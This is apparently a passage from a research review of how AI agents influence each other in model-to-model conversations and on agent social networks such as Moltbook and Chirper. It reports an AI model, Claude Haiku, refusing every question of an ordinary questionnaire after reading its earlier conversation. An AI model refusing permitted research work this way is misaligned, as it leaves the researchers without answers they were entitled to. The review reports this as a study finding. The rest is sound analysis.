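The table gives each model's average pull, along with the spread of its self-play end points and the number of different partners it had.

| Model | Average pull | Spread in self-play | Partners |
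|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.138 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.143 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.540 | 0.072 | 5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.588 | 0.375 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.384 | 1 |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, though the difference with Qwen was too small to be certain. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. But it debated only GPT-4o mini, so we don't know how it would respond to Claude or Grok.

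Chance alone can also make the pull scores positive. Suppose Grok's self-play debate about zoos happened to end unusually far from Claude's. If Grok debated the topic again, even with itself, it would probably end somewhat closer to Claude, and the formula would count that as pull. The effect should be largest for models whose end points vary most, such as Grok and Nemotron. Grok's average pull was above 0.5, yet it never closed more than 12% of the gap with any partner, as one would expect if much of its "pull" were noise.

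Noise can't explain two of the results. It pushes scores up, and Claude Haiku's is low. Gemini Flash's self-play end points were too close together for chance to produce a pull of 0.540. So some models do hold their position in conversation while others give way.

### Habits transfer more easily than opinions

Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement and flattery to find out what was changing in the text. In self-play, comments about the conversation made up about a third of Claude Haiku's contributions to the argument, compared with at most about 12% for any other model. When other models debated Haiku, the share of such comments in their contributions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

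In a debate about banning phones, for example, Haiku asked whether the two speakers had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. Haiku's partners also adopted its bold type, its references to being an AI and its ways of closing a conversation.

Flattery spread from other models, mainly Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. In one debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini complimented each other until they barely mentioned uniforms.

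Opinions changed less predictably. After every turn, each model rated its agreement with six statements on the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift towards neutral, whichever side they started on. In some debates, GPT models that started as opponents became more supportive, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. Grok's messages could become more like its partner's in embedding space while the two still disagreed.

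Most of the debates became friendlier, even though the speakers had standing instructions to believe opposite things. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. If agents on a network behave the same way, long direct exchanges between opponents seem more likely to soften a division than to create one.

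### Which models reach the spiritual phases?

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested whether models from other developers also reach spiritual bliss, using free conversation rather than debate. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between copies of that model. The prompt told each speaker that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent and could explore anything it liked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each transcript into one of six phases. The last two are spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", in which the messages shrink to a few words or symbols.

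Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One pair of Grok copies spent its conversation inventing an endless lawsuit over a flood, and one pair of GPT-4.1 nano copies went from a poem about a "First Weaver" to advice on making a PDF.

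So the spiritual phases are not unique to Claude, and they do not follow model families. Sonnet and Haiku come from the same developer but ended up in different places, while Sonnet ended up near models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It is unclear why models from four developers share this habit. The developers may use similar training text and have similar ideas of a pleasant assistant. The newer models' training text may also include descriptions of Claude's bliss state, which had been public since 2025. Bowman believes that published descriptions of Claude's bad behaviour help cause it, and descriptions of its mysticism could have the same effect.

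Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that end points clustered by model, with some overlap. They reduced the embeddings to a few main directions of variation. On the second, the model's identity explained 43% of the differences between messages, and 72% from turn 20 onwards. However, this direction contains only 7.4% of all the variation in the embeddings, and it largely separates conversations that reached bliss from those that did not. Much of the apparent difference between individual models may therefore be a split between these two kinds of conversation, with several models on each side.

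The opening message and the persona can keep a model out of its usual end state. All five DeepSeek conversations with the standard prompt and "Hello!" as the first message reached the spiritual phases. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the prompt but opened with an arithmetic problem, none of the three conversations did. The two conversations in which the speakers had the persona of a tax accountant, honest in one and crooked in the other, didn't reach those phases either. These samples are small, but they suggest that even a persona with a dull job can be enough to prevent the usual end state.

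What a model has just read also mattered in another experiment. In *Mapping LLM Attractor States*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 the text of 1,000 long chats and asked which part of each felt "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters, and the content of the chat predicted the cluster fairly well. One commenter suspected that the odd question had helped create the clusters. Still, a model doesn't seem to always end up in the same place.

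Conversation also changed the models' answers to questions about the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six of the models two questionnaires, with and without a finished conversation in the prompt. With the conversation included, the models described the world as safer, better, more enticing and more alive, and were more inclined to call truth and morality relative. The shifts were mostly in the same direction across models, so talking to themselves did not make the models' stated beliefs diverge.

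When its conversation was left out of the prompt, Claude Haiku answered all 42 questions in the longer questionnaire. When the conversation was included, it refused every question, so there were no answers to compare. In one refusal, it explained that it would not go back to "performing certainty". The two cases used the same underlying model and differed only in interaction history.

### End regions that could look like groups

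These experiments suggest that copies of one model tend to reinforce the same habits in each other, which makes them more alike. Those habits differ between models, so a conversation between two Claude copies and one between two GPT copies can grow less alike even if both start from the same message. Most models give similar answers to a single question, but their answers may still differ after thirty turns.

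On a network, the second effect could look like a division into groups. Suppose that half of a forum's threads contain only agents running on GPT-5.2 and the other half only agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. After enough replies, an embedding map would probably show one cluster of posts about procedures and another about the nature of AI minds. The posts would be clustered by topic, but no agent would have chosen its company or treated an outsider worse. Conversations between two speakers can't show how agents treat outsiders, because there are none.

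Mixing the models should make the clusters less distinct, since mixed pairs closed about a quarter of the gap in Ko and Geiping's debates. It may also make conversations less repetitive. A commenter on the MATS experiment compressed the transcript files, which shrink more when they contain more repetition. Files from six mixed pairs shrank by a factor of 3 to 4, while files from conversations between copies of the same model (Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini or Grok) shrank by a factor of 9 or more. The comparison is crude, because files that hold more conversations also tend to compress better.

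It is hard to know how much of this carries over to a network with thousands of agents. In the experiments, each speaker had one partner, who answered every message, and the prompt normally contained the whole conversation. An agent on Moltbook reads posts by many authors, may get no reply, and keeps only some notes in its memory files. These differences should interrupt the loop in which each reply strengthens the last. An agent can also leave a thread, and Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns when it had the choice. Most agents also have a persona and other work to do, and the DeepSeek results suggest that either can change where a conversation ends up.

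One simulation gives a small sign that the pattern can survive in a forum. The MATS researcher built a simulated forum from Moltbook's main prompts and some of its data, and ran Claude agents in it. After about 20 turns, three of them were discussing consciousness and congratulating each other on having demonstrated it. Because all the agents ran on Claude, the test can't show what would have happened if some had used another model.

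## Do agents on Moltbook share the same themes and style?

Agents on Moltbook keep writing about the same few subjects in a similar voice. Their underlying models may not be the reason, because most of the agents also use the same software and read the same posting instructions, and some accounts post the same line repeatedly.

### The recurring subjects

Most studies of what agents write about use a method called BERTopic. It turns each post into an embedding, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions and groups posts that lie close together. It then lists the words unusually common in each group, and researchers read those words and some sample posts to name the group.

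In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the titles of 106,136 English posts published up to 4 February. They grouped the titles into 150 clusters and sorted these by hand into six themes. The largest theme was consciousness and identity, with 30.9% of the posts. Many of these were about what happens to an agent between sessions. Code and tools made up 22.0%, tokens and trading 18.0%, greetings and community rituals 15.7%, security 8.0%, and help for humans 5.4%.

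Other teams found much the same subjects. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. The main topics included memory, introductions, consciousness and token minting, in which an agent creates units of a cryptocurrency by publishing a short line of code. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found clusters on all four subjects in 20,040 posts. Even the scientific discussions examined in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) included clusters on agents' memory, identity and consciousness. The data all come from one site and largely from the same few weeks, so the agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

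Each theme's share of posts is less certain than the list of themes, because it depends on the clustering method. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* used an algorithm that puts every post in a cluster, however badly it fits. Price and colleagues used one that excludes posts without enough close neighbours, which removed 64.6% of posts.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, give a lower figure for how much agents write about themselves. They sorted 289,658 English posts into 733 topics, not counting spam and similar material, and classified each topic by what it was about. Topics about agents' own identity, abilities or experiences made up 21.3% of posts, and topics about the outside world made up 62.9%. The topics about agents themselves were only 10.4% of the 733, so agents repeated a few of them heavily.

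### How the software supplies subjects

Dube and colleagues trace several of these themes to the files that OpenClaw puts into an agent's prompt. They inspected the setup of one agent, Corvus, whose SOUL.md file contained lines such as "You're becoming someone" and "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". A second file, IDENTITY.md, gave it a name and compared it to a creature. Reading these files at the start of every session would plausibly lead an agent to post introductions, concerns about its memory and questions about what it is.

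They also counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. Corvus's prompt had about 25,300 before it saw any posts, so a typical post of 200 tokens would be less than 1% of the total. But most of the prompt was general instructions and descriptions of tools. SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md together came to only about 710 tokens, so the length of the prompt isn't evidence that these two files steer the agent.

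Identity files probably explain some of the agents' talk about memory and identity, but nobody has separated their effect from the model's. Dube and colleagues did not test whether the themes disappear when the files are blank. The models might have raised the same subjects without the files, as copies of Claude Opus 4 did when researchers let them talk freely.

Evidence on the effect of the platform's own instructions is more direct, because Moltbook changed them while researchers were collecting data. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March and 41 archived copies of the instruction files. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in m/general, the main forum. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But other posts also fell sharply, and the cryptocurrency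 share only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so the new rule may explain little of the drop.

The instructions also seem to influence where agents post. In all 41 archived copies, m/general was the only forum in the code examples, and it received 63.4% of all posts. Agents may have posted there just because they copied the example.

### When copied posts look like a shared style

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64.1% of the posts in m/general were automated token minting. That would be about 533,000 posts, or 41% of everything on the site. The figure may be too high, because cryptocurrency posts made up between 15% and 53% of m/general in the four weeks for which they give separate numbers. They also say that without the minting, m/general would hold only about 23% of the site's posts, but they subtract the minting posts from m/general and not from the site's total. Subtracting them from both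 gives 38%.

Even a smaller number of copied posts can make a population look much more uniform than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 posts are the same minting command and that every other pair of posts has a cosine similarity of 0.2. There are 4,950 pairs in all, of which 780 are pairs of identical commands, so the average similarity is

(780 × 1 + 4,170 × 0.2) / 4,950 ≈ 0.33

Without the commands, the figure would be 0.20. The commands are almost no evidence of how language models write, because a simple script can publish them without a model.

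Copied posts also produce topic clusters. In Price and colleagues' data, three of the ten largest clusters consisted of minting posts and one consisted of messages verifying an agent's identity for a trading site. Those four held 836 of the 2,659 posts in the ten clusters, or 31%. They held 12% of the 7,094 posts that the algorithm put in any cluster, although Price and colleagues describe their share as nearly a third of all clustered posts. One agent's plea, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", appeared as a title 413 times and was spread over four clusters.

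Some of the measured similarity comes from the embedding software. The largest cluster, with 644 posts, seems to have formed because the posts were in Chinese. Another 116 posts contained only lobster emoji, which the software could not read, so it gave them all the same embedding regardless of how many emoji they had.

### Five communities and their Reddit counterparts

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison between agents and people. It covers five communities that exist under the same name on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, which is for confessions and personal troubles. Its data consist of 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 agents and 189,838 by 81,083 Reddit users, all from the two weeks after Moltbook's launch.

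The agents wrote in a similar style. In posts, they used "I" 72% less often than Reddit users, angry words 77% less often, and "we" about twice as often. They also used longer words and hardly any slang. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, could tell whether a text came from Moltbook or Reddit with 95.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 89 to 95% when Goyal and colleagues trained it on four communities and tested it on the fifth, so it wasn't relying only on subject matter. Removing words such as "moltbook" and "agent" made little difference to a similar classifier.

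This style could come from the models, but the posting instructions and standard persona files could also produce some of it. Agents can also differ in style from Reddit users and still vary a lot among themselves. To test for this variation, Goyal and colleagues took 15 key terms from each community, embedded the passages containing them, and measured how spread out the uses of each term were on each site.

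In offmychest, agents used terms such as "grief" and "family" more uniformly than people did, with a spread of 0.443 for agents and 0.516 for people. In philosophy, people were more uniform, with a spread of 0.396 compared with 0.479 for agents. The differences in the other three communities were smaller.

The average position of the terms also differed between the sites, most of all in offmychest, where the cosine distance was 0.345. In trading and consciousness it was only about 0.08. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the models saw a lot of human philosophy of mind in training and reproduce it well. This may make arguments about consciousness similar on the two sites. Posts in offmychest may differ more because agents have no family troubles of their own to write about.

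### Why the communities sounded alike

To test whether Moltbook's communities sounded alike, Goyal and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict which of the five communities a text came from. It used word counts, giving more weight to words that appear in few texts. They trained it on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every text. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the communities were equally large.

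Two communities, consciousness and philosophy, account for nearly three-quarters of the total difference. Goyal and colleagues give each community an F1 score, which combines the share of its texts that the classifier found with how often the classifier was right when it named that community. For consciousness, the score was 0.510 on Moltbook and 0.806 on Reddit. For philosophy, it was 0.460 on Moltbook and 0.634 on Reddit. The scores for offmychest were almost equal.

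One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the same few models wrote everything. Another is that the same agents posted in several communities and wrote the same way in each. About 34% of the agents posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. Among the 5,042 most active Reddit users, the share was 2.4%.

Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only authors who had posted in a single community. Accuracy on Moltbook rose from 60.3% to 80.2%, while on Reddit it hardly changed, at 73.5%. The overlap between the communities' most distinctive words also fell on Moltbook, from 0.340 to 0.194, where 1 means identical lists.

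The blurring disappeared in the test, even though the remaining agents presumably ran on the same few model families as those removed. It should have remained if shared models had caused it, so the result suggests that the blurring came from shared authors more than from shared models. An agent that posts similar reflections on its memory in both philosophy and consciousness makes the two hard to tell apart, whichever model it uses.

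Restricting the test to agents that wrote in only one community doesn't show that Moltbook's communities are more distinct than Reddit's, because it changes the kind of agent tested. The restriction kept 3,338 of the 5,042 agents. About 42% of all the agents wrote only one text, so they couldn't appear in two communities and would make up roughly 63% of those kept. The more active agents that stayed in one community are likely to include specialists, such as trading bots, and accounts that repeat one advertisement. Both would be easy to classify. Goyal and colleagues do not report how many texts the restriction removed.

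The test may also be flawed, because the paper does not say that the researchers kept each author's texts together when they divided the data. If they did not, the classifier could learn an agent's verbal habits from some of its texts and recognise them in others. When each agent belongs to just one community, recognising the agent is enough to identify the community. The same could happen on Reddit, but it would help the classifier less there because individual users are much harder to recognise.

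### A tight centre and a few outliers

Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the 50 most active authors on each site had written a given text. It was right 89.6% of the time for agents and 45.8% for people. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

Active agents write far more than active Reddit users, which gives a classifier more examples to learn from. Goyal and colleagues therefore reran the test with the same number of texts from each author.

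| Texts per author | Agents identified | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| 25 | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 87.3% | 44.9% |

The gap in accuracy between agents and people was about 44 percentage points in the original test and between 42 and 50 in these tests, so the number of texts does not explain it. The paper's appendix gives slightly different results, such as 75.2% for agents and 33.4% for people with ten texts. Some of the accuracy comes from subject matter, since an agent that always promotes the same product is easy to spot. Using only eight measures of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, the classifier identified 48.6% of the agents' texts and 14.7% of the people's.

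Even so, most agents seem to share a common voice. When Goyal and colleagues mapped the styles of all agents and people with at least five texts, most agents clustered tightly in the center and a few fell far outside, while people were spread more evenly. Individual agents were also more consistent than people from one text to the next, especially in text and sentence length.

A shared default combined with a few distinctive persona prompts would produce this pattern. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents have a SOUL.md that barely differs from the standard one, while ten have unusual instructions, such as to write in verse or talk like a ship's captain. The 90 will write in something close to their models' default style and land near the centre, while the ten will land far from it. Because the software puts each agent's SOUL.md into every prompt, each of the ten will also keep a consistent style,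 whereas a person's style changes with mood and occasion.

The 90 would still be hard to tell apart, so the high accuracy may depend on which agents were tested. The 50 most active accounts are not typical and may include many outliers or accounts that keep reusing one template.

The data can't confirm this explanation, because they include neither the persona prompts nor the models. An outlier might have a vivid SOUL.md, but it might also run on an unusual model, be a script, or have an owner who writes the posts. Agents in the central mass could have similar models, similar prompts or both.

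### Profiles that don't match the posts

Public profiles seem to be a poor substitute for the missing persona prompts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the short descriptions on more than 108,000 Moltbook profiles and found them very similar. About 62% related the agent to AI or technology, and 18.3% described it as a helper or assistant. They also found that 97.9% of agents had never posted in a community that matched their description.

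However, a profile is only a public label, not the persona prompt that the model reads. An agent may have a bland profile and a detailed SOUL.md, or the reverse, so the mismatch doesn't show that agents ignore their personas.

A mismatch between agents' profiles and the communities they post in may not show that they ignore their profiles. Most posts went to m/general, which matches no particular interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of the communities they analysed, so an agent with a profile about AI could have written about AI in most communities and still have counted as a mismatch.

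Their other measure has a similar problem. The words in an agent's profile and posts overlapped by only 2.3% on average. This overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two texts combined. Suppose a profile has ten different words and the agent's posts have 200, including all ten. The overlap is 10/200, or 5%, which is the highest possible for vocabularies of those sizes.

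The communities' names didn't reliably indicate their contents either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no posts about travel in the travel community. They sorted posts into 13 topics and classed 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts as mixtures. In a typical community, the leading topic made up 23% of posts, whereas an equal split would give each topic about 8%. Their description of these communities as containing every topic "in roughly equal proportions" is therefore too strong.

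*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that posts matched their communities' names more closely, with 73% of posts in the philosophy community about consciousness and identity and 66% of those in the crypto community about tokens. The studies probably disagree partly because they use different categories. A post about whether an AI can be conscious might count as consciousness in one scheme and as AI and technology in the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues also covered another month of posts, when the communities may have drifted further from their names. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found this kind of drift on the site.

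### Religions, coin promoters and "we agents"

Some agents announced that they belonged to a group. The best-known group is Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. To count as a faction, it would need identifiable members who stayed with it and favoured one another over outsiders.

There is good evidence of religious writing. Price and colleagues found several clusters of posts with words such as "eternal prompt" and "amen", and Brach and colleagues found one with "sacred", "church" and "covenant". However, these clusters don't show which agents were members of the religion. Lobster emoji and phrases from the religion also appeared in ordinary greetings, which suggests that many agents used them as symbols of Moltbook as a whole.

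The evidence that the religion persisted is poor. Price and colleagues found that the share of posts containing at least one of 26 religious words fell from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.5% on 8 February. The site was growing so fast that the number of religious posts may still have risen, and words like "faith" don't always refer to this religion. But few accounts of any kind lasted long, with only 23.6% active over a period of at least a day within the 12 days studied.

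None of these studies measured whether believers favoured one another. Moltbook's public data show how many votes a post received but not who cast them, so researchers can't check whether Crustafarians voted for fellow believers, though they could compare replies instead. Price and colleagues mention disputes over doctrine, which might indicate rival camps, but they did not follow the accounts involved.

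A group of 14 accounts looks more like a faction. They all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano, had names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, and formed a tight cluster in a network map. But Price and colleagues linked two agents on the map whenever both had posted in the same community, so accounts that advertise in the same few places will be linked even if they never reply to each other. The matching names also suggest that one person or team may have run the accounts.

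Links based on comments show less division than links based on shared membership. When Price and colleagues used an algorithm to divide the network of commenters and post authors into communities, 69.6% of the links ran between communities. Their settings favoured small communities, which raises that figure, but there is little sign that agents comment mainly within their own community.

Agents also rarely argued. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to earlier messages, and it labelled 0.01% of the relations as conflicts. The model may have missed polite disagreement, and a faction can favour its members without arguing with anyone, but open hostility between groups would probably have produced more conflicts than that.

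Agents often use "we", which might suggest a broader group identity. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, looked for such an identity in posts from 19 April to 3 May. They defined a strong identity claim as a post whose writer speaks for AI agents as a group and also does at least two of the following: claims a shared situation, contrasts agents with others such as humans or AI companies, or says what agents are owed or threatened by.

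Cha and Kim's main sample had 1,362 posts by 227 authors, mostly about outside events such as court rulings, security breaches and new models. Using a Qwen model, they found 78 strong claims. Only 26 authors (11%) made any, and two of them wrote 44% of the claims. Posts about legal matters seemed especially likely to contain strong claims, at 11.9% compared with 3.0% of posts not about outside events. But one author wrote 46% of the strong claims in legal posts, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for repeated posts by the same authors.

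Even the count of 78 may be too high, because when Cha and Kim had Claude Sonnet check 50 of the claims, it agreed with only 19. Both judges were language models, so it is unknown how many a person would have accepted. Other agents did not seem to reward the claims, since posts containing them received no more comments than similar posts without them. However, Cha and Kim did not test votes or who wrote the comments.

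The "we" in these posts also meant AI agents in general rather than a faction on Moltbook. The outsiders were usually AI companies, regulators or humans.

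## Do agents on these networks change through contact with each other?

Agents on Moltbook write about similar subjects in a similar style, but this doesn't show whether they influenced one another. To find out, researchers have to track the same agents over time and check whether their posts change after they read, reply to or follow other agents.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether Moltbook as a whole was becoming more uniform and whether individual agents were changing. It used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February, excluding posts that appeared word for word more than 1,000 times. It represented each post as an embedding for both tests.

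### A stable average of dissimilar posts

Li, Li and Zhou averaged the embeddings of each day's posts to get a daily centre. After the first few days, the centres of different days had a cosine similarity close to 1, but the average similarity between individual posts from different days stayed low.

These two results are compatible. Suppose Monday and Tuesday each have two posts, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both days have their centre at (0.5, 0.5), so the centres have a similarity of 1. The four pairs of a Monday post and a Tuesday post have similarities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

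A stable centre is therefore weak evidence of a shared culture. Any large population will have one if its mix of subjects stays the same, even if its members never read each other. Two hostile camps of constant size would also have a stable centre.

A better test for camps is whether posts were gathering into tighter clusters. Li, Li and Zhou measured each post's similarity to its ten nearest posts from the same day. This similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off. The early rise may just reflect the growing number of posts, because a post tends to have closer neighbours when there are more to choose from. If agents had been forming ever narrower groups, the similarity should have kept rising.

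The vocabulary didn't settle either. Phrases of one to five words kept entering and leaving use at a steady rate. The measured rate of loss is probably too high towards the end of the data, because a rare phrase counts as lost after its last recorded appearance, even if agents used it again after the data ends on 8 February.

### Three tests of individual agents

A site can look stable while its members change in ways that cancel out, so Li, Li and Zhou also tested individual agents.

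The drift test covered agents with at least ten posts. Li, Li and Zhou split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and averaged the embeddings in each half:

drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

Drift was modest, and smallest among the agents that posted most. Its direction varied from agent to agent, with no common trend. To see whether agents were moving towards the middle of the site, the team also calculated:

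movement = cos(late average, site average) − cos(early average, site average)

The results centred on zero, so agents were about as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

Busy agents may appear steadier because their measurements average over more posts. Suppose an agent never changes, and any two of its posts have a similarity of 0.4 on average. If it has ten posts, split into two halves of five, chance differences between the halves would produce a drift of about 0.23. With 100 posts, the drift would be about 0.03. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that small samples may explain some of the drift in less active agents.

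The vote test examined whether agents write more of what other agents reward. It took an agent's posts in windows of, for example, ten. Within a window, it averaged the top 30% of posts by score and the bottom 30%, then checked whether the next window moved towards the first average and away from the second. With distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity, the measure is:

net progress = [distance(next, low) − distance(current, low)] − [distance(next, high) − distance(current, high)]

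Suppose an agent's high-scoring posts are about money, at (1, 0), and its low-scoring posts are about religion, at (0, 1). Its current window averages (1, 1), which is at a distance of 0.29 from both. Its next window averages (2, 1), so the agent has moved towards money. The distance to the high-scoring posts falls to 0.11, and the distance to the low-scoring posts rises to 0.55. Net progress is (0.55 − 0.29) − (0.11 − 0.29) = 0.44.

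The agent might have moved towards money for other reasons, such as a new task from its owner. Li, Li and Zhou therefore shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and repeated the calculation. If votes guide agents, the real scores should give higher net progress than the shuffled ones. Instead, both sets of results centred on zero and almost completely overlapped.

The comment test looked at what happened after an agent commented on another agent's post. It compared that post with, for example, the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

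influence = average similarity afterwards − average similarity before

As a baseline, the team repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on, to account for news or fashions that affect everyone. The results again centred on zero and looked much like the baseline. The vote test and the comment test both gave the same result when the team compared short word sequences instead of embeddings, so agents weren't copying phrases either.

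Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders a faction might gather around. They ranked agents each day by who commented on whom, giving more weight to comments from highly ranked agents. The top agents changed from day to day. They then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. But 81% of all posts in their data received comments, so agents may have ignored these particular posts.

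### What the zeros leave open

These results are good evidence against strong, general influence during Moltbook's first 12 days, but much weaker evidence against small or slow effects, or effects on only a few agents.

The tests could only include very active agents. The average author had written about 7.5 posts, so at most 19% can have written the 40 posts needed to fill both windows of the comment test, and at most 37% can have written the 20 needed for the vote test.

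Among the agents that qualified, an average could easily hide a responsive minority. If 5% of agents moved 0.1 closer to the posts they commented on and the rest didn't move, the average would rise by only 0.005, which would be hard to see on a chart of the results. Heavy commenters could make the problem worse, because the comment test counts events rather than agents. Three accounts wrote a quarter of all the comments, and if they also wrote enough posts to qualify, they may have supplied much of the data.

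The long windows also dilute brief effects. If an agent's next post moved 0.2 closer to the one it had just answered and the following 19 posts didn't, the measured influence would be 0.01.

Votes may have been too scarce for agents to learn anything from them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts on Moltbook had no upvotes, so in many windows the "high" and "low" posts may have had the same score. An agent also can't respond to votes unless they appear in its prompt or memory files.

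Embeddings also barely reflect which side a post takes, so an agent that switched from opposing AI rights to supporting them might hardly move. An agent that became loyal to a particular author but kept writing about the same subjects wouldn't move at all.

The biggest gap for the question of factions is that the movement measure compared agents with the average of the whole site. An agent that joined a group of poets would move towards them, which could take it further from the site's average. Agents could all be converging on their own groups while the measure stayed at zero.

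### "Underlying model or initial prompt"

Agents did not seem to respond to votes or to the posts they answered, so Li, Li and Zhou infer by elimination that the agents' behaviour comes from their "underlying model or initial prompt". They did not know which model any agent used and could not read the agents' persona prompts.

Other causes would make an agent just as steady. Its owner may keep giving it the same job, a script may fill in the same template, or the agent may read notes about its earlier posts at every session and continue as before. In that last case, the agent's interaction history would be keeping it stable.

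Some of the agents' steadiness may also come from Moltbook's instructions staying the same. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents changed quickly when the site changed the steps in its checklist. After a redesign at the start of March, for example, the number of daily posts halved. Agents mostly ignored looser advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it a step in the checklist.

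Even if the inference is right, it leaves open the most important question, which is whether an agent's behavior comes from its underlying model or its SOUL.md. A Claude agent that writes about poetry every day might do so because of either one. Researchers have tried to separate the two by swapping models and SOUL.md files in their own agents.

### Later evidence from Moltbook

Data from the following weeks at first seem to contradict the vote test. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a month of posts and the same embedding model. They compared what 9,214 agents posted before and after their highest-scoring posts with the agents' public self-descriptions. In 71% of cases, the later posts matched the description less well, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards draw agents away from their stated personas.

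But they describe no comparison like the shuffled scores. Over their first seven days, agents also moved away from their descriptions in their posts and comments, regardless of votes, so splitting each agent's record at a random post might produce a similar fall. Token minting could add to the fall. On 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end, accounts published 356,389 posts for a token-trading scheme, 96% of that day's total. An agent that had its best-scoring post on 5 February and then minted tokens would seem to have abandoned its persona because of a reward.

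When Feng and colleagues paired texts with the descriptions of random agents, the typical similarity was 0.49. This is puzzling because it is higher than either average for agents' own descriptions. The two analyses may not have used the same scale.

A better test, by Li, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, covers 100 days and looks at separate forums (submolts) instead of the whole site. It includes 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents in 42 submolts, leaving out the catch-all m/general. Posts clearly became more alike over time in 12 submolts and more varied in eight. The average difference in vocabulary between submolts also rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a measure where 0 means identical word use. Some of this rise could come from falling activity, because small samples of words overlap less.

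This local convergence, which a site-wide average could miss, came from turnover. The agents that stayed in these submolts for a long time did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the average of the submolt they chose than to that of a random other submolt, and agents whose posts were typical of a submolt stayed active longer. Posts closer to a submolt's average also tended to get higher scores.

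The result for newcomers is partly to be expected, since an agent that posts in a philosophy forum will usually write about philosophy. The result for staying longer is also flawed, because *Attraction, Not Adaptation* measured how typical a post was against a weekly submolt average that left out that post but included the author's other posts. Agents that post a lot therefore shift the average towards their own writing and look more typical. The finding that long-standing members did not converge doesn't depend on either measure, and it is the strongest evidence that groups on Moltbook form by selection.

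Agents do respond to what they read. In Feng and colleagues' data, 13.7% of the comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that about 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, compared with about 20% of all comments. Most replies to negative messages were neutral, and there was little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next. The effect of a message may last only while its text is in the model's prompt.

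### Homophily and influence on Chirper

The results from Chirper differ, and its data are better suited to the question because they cover about a year and record who followed whom and when.

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper agents. They represented each agent by the average embedding of its posts and used an algorithm to divide the follow network into communities. On average, an agent was 1.22 times as similar to members of its own community as to random outsiders.

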